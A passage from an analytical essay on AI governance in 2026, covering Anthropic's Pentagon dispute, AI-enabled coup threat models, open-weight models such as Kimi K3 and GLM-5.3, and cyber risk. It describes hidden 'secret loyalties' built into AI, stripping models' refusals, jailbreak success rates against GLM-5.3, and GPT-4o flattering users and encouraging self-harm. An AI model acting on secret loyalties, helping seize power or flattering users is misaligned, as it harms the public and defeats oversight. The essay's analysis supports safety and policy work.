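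The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

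### Who should decide what the military may do?

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public did not choose Amodei and can't remove him. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case, argued that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm.

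This argument would be especially strong if officers had to ask a company's permission during an operation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed something close to this at a December 2025 meeting, when they said the Pentagon would have to call the company for authorisation if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say over operations beyond its two limits. But even if the company offers to make exceptions, it still decides whether to grant one.

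The argument for letting suppliers refuse is that a lawful action can still be a serious abuse, particularly when the law is older than the technology. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people. No staff could read them all, which gives those people some protection even without a law. A model could read everything in a few days. Congress may eventually address this, but until it does, "all lawful uses" would include having a model read the records.

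A single company's refusal is a weak check, though, because the government can turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, and by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk. Kraakman's gatekeepers can be replaced in the same way. Anthropic's refusal did start a public argument about the two uses, which a quiet agreement would not have done.

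Neither side disputes that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, but it matters more to other companies whether the Pentagon may also punish a supplier for saying no. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the broadest penalty, his ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. But Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. case, warned that the designation alone would force Anthropic's replacement to choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA also thinks the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. If refusal can cost a company billions of dollars, few will refuse, and this check on government power will mostly disappear even if companies keep the formal right to refuse.

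### Seizing power with AI

The case for refusal is strongest when a leader wants help in taking or keeping power illegally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers had to obey and officials had to carry out orders, and sometimes enough of them refused for a coup to fail. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group might no longer need their consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

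- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone builds a hidden allegiance into AI systems, which the army or government then adopts without knowing about it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI far stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack or develop weapons.

A head of state is in the best position to demand open loyalty from AI systems. The executives of an AI company are better placed to build in secret loyalties, or to keep the strongest model for themselves. The danger therefore remains when control moves from a company to the state, and could get worse if the same people end up with both sets of powers.

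The paper's safeguards are meant to restrain both companies and governments. It recommends that companies train their models to refuse to help with coups, write the same rule into their government contracts, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and share strong capabilities with several independent institutions. It recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against merging frontier development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

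These arguments are about the future, since nobody has yet carried out a coup in this way and AI can't yet replace most of what an army does. But the historical premise is sound, and several of the safeguards would be useful even if the worst cases never happen. Independent testing, for example, would address both the worry about secret loyalties and Michael's similar worry, as a customer, about hidden changes in future versions of Claude.

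The Pentagon dispute also shows how these safeguards could fail. "All lawful uses" doesn't include a coup, but a leader attempting one would almost certainly claim the orders were lawful. The paper therefore recommends building the refusal into the model and the contract beforehand. Under the D.C. Circuit's interpretation, however, a supplier's motives are irrelevant if it might make a product fail to do what the military wants. A company that trained its model to refuse certain orders, and told the Pentagon so, could arguably qualify as a supply chain risk for that reason.

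### Taking the decision away from companies

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop anyone from building the most powerful AI systems, and in September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

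Under such a ban, no company would decide whether a superintelligent system was safe enough to release. But someone would still have to decide which systems have the precursor traits, and Reason objects that the definition would cover models people already use. If the new department made those decisions, it would have more power over AI developers than Lutnick claimed in June, and developers would need published reasons and a right of appeal even more.

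## Does releasing model weights reduce corporate power?

Publishing a model's weights takes the decision about who may use it away from both the company and the government, whereas a government that overrules a company takes over the decision itself. How much publishing weights weakens the largest companies depends on what else people need to use the model and who sells it to them. In July 2026, a Chinese model prompted an argument about this across most of the American technology industry.

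### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July. At first it was available only through Moonshot's own service, but the company published the weights by 27 July, as promised. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as the largest open-weight model so far. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to the reseller LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*. That is less than a third of the price of Claude Fable 5. British and American government testers rated K3's cyber abilities well below those of other leading models.

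Some US officials already wanted to keep Chinese models out of American companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 they considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing them without a licence. They also considered an official security warning, new supply-chain rules, and an order making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped every plan, but some of those colleagues had since left, and K3 revived the idea.

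Within days the administration had narrowed its target. According to Lawfare, Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale. Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in particular, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). They defended open-weight models in general, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounted to theft. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared, so Moonshot could probably have used its answers only late in training,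 though late training can still improve a model a great deal.

By mid-October, the US government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

### The letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter defending open weights. Google and OpenAI initially held back but signed within days. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the best-known company not to sign.

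The letter's signatories argue that open weights counter concentrated power by increasing competition and giving customers more control. If many companies can adapt and sell the same model, they have to compete for customers, and the signatories expect this competition to spread to cloud services, chips and applications. They also argue that a company that holds the weights can keep its data to itself, change the model to suit its work and move it to another supplier, so no single provider can lock it in. The letter does not mention China or K3.

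The signatories also argue that closed models can become single points of failure. When a whole economy depends on a few of them, a fault or break-in at one company can affect everyone. They could have cited 12 June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all its customers after the government's order. A business running its own copy of an open model would have kept working. But a very popular open model can be a weak point too, because any flaw in its weights is in every copy and the developer cannot repair the copies remotely.

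The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban on releasing weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask it not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft.

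### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei responded in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called such models a public good when they have no dangerous capabilities, and agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He added that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do little for security, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

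He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He thought testing before release should settle such questions. He did not respond to the argument about single points of failure.

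Amodei's greatest concern was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. For that danger, he argued, it makes no difference whether a model's weights are public, since the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He proposed three measures:

- Keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
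- Crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

None of these would ban open weights, but the first two would slow the Chinese companies that publish most of the best open models. There is already some evidence of this. A US rule that came into force on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centres. If it loses that access entirely, Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases instead of six months, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Americans could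 therefore end up with fewer good open models even without a ban. That loss for decentralisation may be worth accepting if Amodei is right about the military danger.

An Axios report casts some doubt on his denial. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies approached officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source was anonymous and the article did not name the labs, so both accounts could be true.

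### Who stood to gain

Most of the signatories would profit from what they were asking for. Models and the chips that run them are complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Free models therefore help companies that sell chips or rent out computers. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big customers of Nvidia, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, and that users of open models could eventually replace them as Nvidia's main customers. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers. Fireworks AI, Baseten and Together AI, which also signed, make money by hosting open models for others.

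Companies that build applications want cheaper models. An executive at Replit, which sells AI coding tools, told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. OpenAI sells closed models, so its interest is less obvious. Forlini suggests it may fear that officials will decide which models companies can offer.

A cheap open model of nearly the same quality threatens Anthropic's business of selling access to its models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". But commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position. Google and Amazon both signed, even though Google also sells closed models and both companies have invested heavily in Anthropic.

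These interests help explain what the letter leaves out. Most of the signatories buy or host models, so they want competition among model developers. They predict more competition in chips and cloud services too, but nothing they ask for would make a chip or cloud company share its technology or lower its prices. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) expects customisable models to spread through the whole economy while a few companies control frontier models.

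### Where open weights create rivals

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West had made the general version of this objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that people can examine, reuse and extend a published model. But building and running AI also takes computing power, data, labour and software tools, and a few large companies dominate these. They conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power. Openness can even increase it, because outsiders who build on a company's free tools improve them at no cost to the company.

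The objection is strongest at the chip layer of the supply chain. A single company in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Publishing weights creates no rival to that company. It slightly affects chip designers such as Nvidia, because anyone who holds the weights can adapt a model to another company's chips, whereas the developer of a closed model chooses the chips for everyone. Feng reports that K3 soon ran on chips designed by Alibaba and Huawei. Training is a much harder job, and Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for that.

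Open weights do more for competition in cloud services. Any company with enough computers can host an open model, while only the developer and its chosen partners can host a closed one. The number of hosting companies on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 78 to 131 in a year, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). But the largest cloud companies can host open models too, and most users of a very big model will have to rent computers from somebody. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

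A licence can also limit this competition. Moonshot AI's licence for *Kimi-K3* lets companies use the model internally for free. But a company that sells access to AI models, and whose group took in more than $20 million in any 12 months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. It adds that courts might treat a plain download as a transfer of information that the US government cannot easily prohibit, but that sanctions could clearly cover a contract with Moonshot because it is a business deal.

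Releasing model weights only partly reduces the advantage large companies get from data. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their training data, so a rival still has to gather its own. But K3's licence does not stop people from training other models on K3's outputs, while Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model also keeps the records of how its staff use it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how large technology companies otherwise gather such records and use them to improve their next products.

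Open weights create competition most directly between models. Moonshot started in 2023 and owns no large cloud business, yet within about three years it was competing with the leading American labs. Its rise is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the objection, that newcomers cannot challenge companies that control the infrastructure. But the November chip rule showed how much Moonshot still depended on infrastructure that others control.

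Companies that build AI applications also benefit from open models. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on an earlier Kimi model, and Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models in their services, according to the Chinese outlet Phoenix in *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). Open models are especially important to Cursor because the leading labs sell their own coding tools, and without open models it would have to buy models from these competitors. But the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that only 10% of AI developers train models further for their own purposes, as Cursor did, and that 91% of those rely on outside partners to do it, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

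The last layer is distribution, or how products reach users. A company that owns an operating system, a search engine or an office suite can put its own model in front of its customers, and free weights don't give anyone else that audience. Even Meta has trouble with distribution. As Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI*, it now makes a leading model but has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell it through.

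Widder and his co-writers did not claim that openness achieves nothing. Their argument is strongest for chips, training and distribution, which open weights barely affect, and weaker for hosting and applications, where a downloadable model gives many companies a choice they did not have before.

### How much of the market do three companies hold?

An employee of Reflection, which also signed the July letter, wrote the World Economic Forum article that put three providers' share of American companies' AI use at 88%. But the figure comes from *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a December report from Menlo Ventures. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, a closed lab.

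Menlo surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. It asked what share of their AI work used each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's operations, and compared the results with public financial reports where it could. Anthropic's share was 40%, OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%. These shares approximate spending on models through APIs. They exclude consumers and other countries, and they reflect little of the use by companies that run downloaded models on their own machines without paying for access.

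The figure is also out of date. According to Menlo Ventures' *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by September 2026 Anthropic's share had risen to 55% and OpenAI's to 31%, while Google's had fallen to 9%, for a combined 95%. On this measure, spending became more concentrated in the same year that open models came closest to the frontier.

Token counts give a different impression. Besides the data from Menlo and OpenRouter, *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers the AI traffic handled by its publisher, the software company Vercel.

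| Source and date | Whose use it covers | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | US companies | 19% | 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | Applications that reach models through Vercel | 29% | Under 4% |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Developers choosing from many companies' models | 73–78% | Just over 25% |

OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so its figures probably overstate how popular open models are elsewhere. Menlo has invested in OpenRouter too. But open models have a much larger share of use than of spending in all three sets of data, and the reason is price. If *u* is their share of tokens, and *p* and *q* are the average prices of an open and a closed token, their share of spending is

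*s* = *u* × *p* / (*u* × *p* + (1 − *u*) × *q*).

Guancha gives Menlo's average prices as $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, if open models process 19% of tokens, they receive about 4% of spending, which matches Menlo's figure. Their small share of spending therefore partly reflects how much customers save by using them.

Cheap open models might also limit what closed labs charge. Patience argues that open models can set prices without winning much of the market. This is plausible for routine work that does not need the best model, such as summarising documents. It is less convincing for the hardest work, since customers still pay closed labs more than five times as much per token on average. Figures from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, also suggest that companies mostly add open models to what they already buy. In July,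 only 6.1% of Ramp customers that spend on AI were paying for platforms that serve open models (Fortune, 2026). These customers were unusually heavy users of AI, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no sign that they were replacing OpenAI or Anthropic.

A company's power over its customers depends on more than its market share. Marciniak thinks private power over people's rights is most worrying when four conditions coincide: the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Open weights mostly affect the second condition. A customer with a good open model in reserve can leave if its supplier raises prices or closes its account. Having that option protects the customer even if it never leaves, but how much depends on how easily it can switch. Only 11% of teams in an earlier Menlo survey had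 changed provider in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Some of the others were no doubt satisfied, but moving a large system to a new model also takes time and testing.

### Who publishes the next model?

People who download a model can keep it indefinitely, but they depend on its developer for a better one. Meta was the main American supplier of open models until 2025. After releasing Llama 4 that April, it published no major successor for months. Open models' share of American companies' AI use fell from 19% to 11%, and Tully and colleagues partly attribute the fall to Llama's stagnation.

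In late 2025, Chinese models made up about a tenth of American companies' use of open models. By September 2026, they accounted for 89% of those companies' spending on open models, and Kimi alone accounted for 61%, according to Guancha. That makes Kimi's share of the open market larger than Anthropic's share of the whole market. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, can't switch off the copies people already have, but if it stopped releasing new weights, many American companies would have to find another source of improvements.

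Developers could well stop releasing weights, because they do so when it suits their business. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and Interconnected reports that the company opened later versions because the first had attracted so little interest. Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. In October 2026 Meta launched a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open. A company that does this gives outsiders a useful model but keeps the weights of its best one private.

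Competition among open developers offers some protection. When Meta fell behind, users could turn to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. But all three are in China, and export controls or a change of policy in Beijing could affect them all at once.

### Countries with little computing power

Most countries can either rent a foreign company's closed model or run an open one that someone else trained. The US order of June 2026 showed the risk of renting, since it covered every foreign user of Fable 5, including those in allied countries. A hospital abroad that has downloaded an open model can keep using it after such an order. It can also keep patients' records on its own machines and adapt the model to a local language for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one from scratch.

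A health ministry that downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run it. In late November, one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $7.19 an hour to rent, according to an index cited by The Business Times. At that price, a server with eight of them, which has enough memory to hold K3, would cost about $500,000 a year. A health ministry could afford that, though one server can handle only a limited number of users at once. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, fits on two ordinary desktop computers (Mac Studios), according to Patience.

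A country that runs a released model has no say in how the next one behaves. The World Economic Forum article warns that relying on Chinese open models raises questions about censorship and control, and recommends that countries develop their own. Its author works for a company that builds such models, but the concern is reasonable. Training a rival to K3 would take far more computing power than running K3, and a country would have to buy or rent most of that power from the same few suppliers. Marciniak notes that without it, a country's researchers may be able to study smaller models but not reproduce or challenge the leading companies' claims about their best ones.

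## Who is responsible for safety after the weights are released?

A health ministry that downloads a model no longer needs the developer to keep it running, but it takes over safety work that the developer does for customers of its own service. Others who download the model may skip that work, and a few will try to undo the safety work the developer did before release.

### What the developer gives up

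In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights that was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies people already had.

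Each of those people would have had to hear about the correction and choose to install it, and Tse and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this. A business that had fine-tuned the faulty version would have to repeat the work on the new one, and an attacker who found the fault useful would keep using the faulty version. When many products rest on a few open models, one uncorrected flaw can make them all fail in the same way.

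The developer also can no longer directly see what people do with the model. Tse and colleagues suggest looking for signs of misuse by studying abuse on comparable hosted services, checking the modified versions that people post publicly, and sharing warnings with other companies. They accept that these methods do not fully replace direct monitoring. A company that runs its own service can also mark the images and text it produces so that others can recognise them as AI-generated. Someone running a private copy can leave the marks out, which makes a fake video harder to trace.

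People who have a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, and sometimes weaken them by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A start-up that fine-tunes a model to summarise contracts could therefore unintentionally make it less safe before selling it.

Because few measures work once the weights are released, Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to be stricter before release. A developer should estimate what a skilled, well-funded outsider could get out of the model by retraining it, and should treat an ability as dangerous at a lower level than it would in a closed model. It should also consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it and how much harm society could absorb. It then decides, based on this assessment, whether to publish the weights, release them in stages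 or only to vetted users, or withhold them.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't quantify any of these judgements. Two careful companies could look at the same test results and decide differently, and each would be judging its own product.

### Following one model down the chain

Suppose a lab publishes a model, and a stranger removes its refusals of harmful requests and uploads the altered version to a site like Hugging Face. An attacker downloads it, runs it on chips rented from a cloud company, and uses it to break into a hospital's computer systems. A software firm builds a health assistant on the same altered version without checking what has changed, and the assistant gives a patient dangerous advice.

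| | What it can still do | Proposed duty | Where responsibility falls through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Publish warnings and corrected versions | Worst-case tests, full documentation and an emergency plan before release | It cannot see or stop anyone's use |
| Modifier | Test the altered version and describe the changes | A developer's duties after a significant change | It may be anonymous, and small changes rarely count |
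| Hosting site | Remove files and ask for documentation | Identity checks and monitoring | Copies circulate elsewhere |
| Computing provider | Check who is paying and close accounts | Identity checks on customers | It rarely sees what customers run, and attackers may own their machines |
| Deployer | Filter, log and limit its own service | Its own safety procedures, and liability for defects | An attacker who runs the model privately will do none of this |

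The stranger who altered the model did the most to make it dangerous, yet probably has no duties under AI law. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats a modifier as a developer once the changes significantly affect the model's capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the model's refusals might do that, but it would take far too little computing power to meet the European Commission's one-third test. Someone who knowingly helped an attacker might be prosecuted under criminal law, if investigators could identify them.

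The site that hosts a model is easier to find than a stranger who modifies and uploads it. Tse and colleagues think most practical oversight happens on such sites, because outsiders can find a model, read its documentation and examine its altered versions there. But conditions on the original model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Researchers are developing ways to infer which model a copy descends from, or to hide an identifying mark in the weights, so that a site could recognise a renamed copy. A determined person can defeat both methods. If a dominant site policed uploads strictly, one company would decide which models most of the world could easily download, which is close to the kind of power that open weights are supposed to break up.

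Tse and colleagues say little about companies that rent out chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, which could help investigators after an attack. Requiring providers to inspect what customers run would be much more intrusive. A hospital, for example, may have chosen to rent chips so that no AI company could read its patients' records. Some providers also wouldn't cooperate. Saxe expects a black market in access to strong open models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords, and sellers there would have no reason to check their customers.

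Calabresi's test of who could avoid an accident most cheaply points fairly clearly to the software firm in the case of the health assistant. The firm knew that patients would use the assistant, and it could have tested the altered model and added filters. The original developer knew neither the firm nor the patient.

It is much harder to say who besides the attacker should answer for the attack on the hospital. The stranger is anonymous, the hosting site may have had thousands of similar files, and the cloud company saw only a paying customer. That leaves the developer as the last identifiable party that could certainly have prevented this use of its model, by not publishing it. Tse and colleagues say it is not yet settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

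A legislature could settle the question by making developers pay for harm done with their models. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study of AI and cybersecurity, called for clearer liability for cyber harms. But if developers had to pay for all the harm anyone did with their models, few would release any, even models that give attackers nothing new. A fairer rule would base liability on how much danger the release added.

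### How much danger does one release add?

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing a model's weights adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The US government adopted the idea in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported on open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act. That was reasonable at the time, but the models the report considered were far weaker than those of 2026.

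Some harm is already well documented. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Evidence on hacking comes mostly from tests of what models can do rather than from counts of attacks.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months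 earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from four months before.

GLM-5.2 may also be cheaper for attackers to use. A long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it resembled. The network had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

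Later models have changed these results slightly. In joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps on the same network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed it to help build attacks.

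Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported the company's own figures, in which the model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78%). Outsiders have since found it strong but not equal to the best. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

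These lags probably understate what an attacker gains. In the K3 assessment, the testers switched off the filters around the closed models to measure the models' full ability. A criminal using the public service would face those filters, so an open model that is six months behind but never refuses could be more useful.

The comparison also depends heavily on what a release is measured against. Once one strong open model is available, another of the same quality adds very little risk, so every developer except the first can say that its release is harmless. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate across releases. If each of ten models makes attacks 3% more effective than the one before, together they make attacks about 34% more effective (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), although no single release looked serious. Comparing each model with the tools of a year or two earlier would reveal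 the trend, but it would also hold the tenth developer responsible for increases that the other nine caused.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September, five Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit.

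Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent evidence for its claim about GLM-5.3's abilities is important. CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier, which partly supports the claim. The model's exact level is less certain. If Barry's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 was about as capable on its release as the best closed models of January or February, which would put it somewhat below Mythos Preview. Anthropic and Barry may be measuring different things, because a model can be unusually good at building attacks and weaker at other cyber tasks.

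GLM-5.3 would still have been dangerous if it had resisted every trick that Anthropic tried, because a skilled attacker who has the weights can remove its refusals. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights. Stronger refusals would still have been worth having, because they slow down people who lack the skill to remove them, but the harder decision was whether to publish such a capable model at all.

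In June, Anthropic had used marginal risk to defend Fable 5, arguing that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The two positions are compatible, because building a complete attack is much harder than the demonstration in June. But the argument suited Anthropic's business both times.

Anthropic's critics mostly dispute what should follow from findings like these. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes their arguments. They fear that a handful of companies will control AI if strong models stay closed. Some compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose large community finds and repairs its flaws. They also cite Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate the July intrusion.

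The comparison with Linux is only partly convincing. A programmer can read Linux's code, find the faulty line and change it, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. The Hugging Face case is better evidence, since an open model helped a defender when the closed ones refused.

### Defenders, attackers and the difference between software and viruses

A cheap model that anyone can run might help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a Wired article, describes GLM-5.3 as a potential gift to companies that want to check their systems. Z.ai released it alongside OpenVuln, a service that scans code for weaknesses. An open model also lets a bank scan its code without sending it to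 anyone else.

A security fix protects only those who install it. A hospital may take months to update an old scanner, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. AISI therefore describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Releasing a very capable open model gives defenders less time to do this.

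Saxe thinks attackers have gained a head start over defenders. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, attackers got a near-frontier model they could run in secret, while most defenders had no access to Anthropic's Mythos. Lawfare also argued that it was too late to confine offensive AI to well-meaning users, citing a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If Saxe and Lawfare are right, restricting defenders' access to the strongest closed models does little to stop attackers and leaves many organisations less prepared.

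Nobody has counted the attacks that open models have enabled or prevented, so neither side can show that it is right overall. The balance probably changes with time. Just after a large jump in models' abilities, attackers can exploit old flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Years later, attackers may have much less to exploit because organisations have used the same tools to repair flaws.

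Defenders start from a worse position in biology than in cybersecurity, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing before anyone can use it. Amodei made a similar point in his reply to the July letter on open weights. We also can't infer how close open models are to the frontier in biology from their lag in cyber abilities, and AISI warns readers not to apply its results to other fields.

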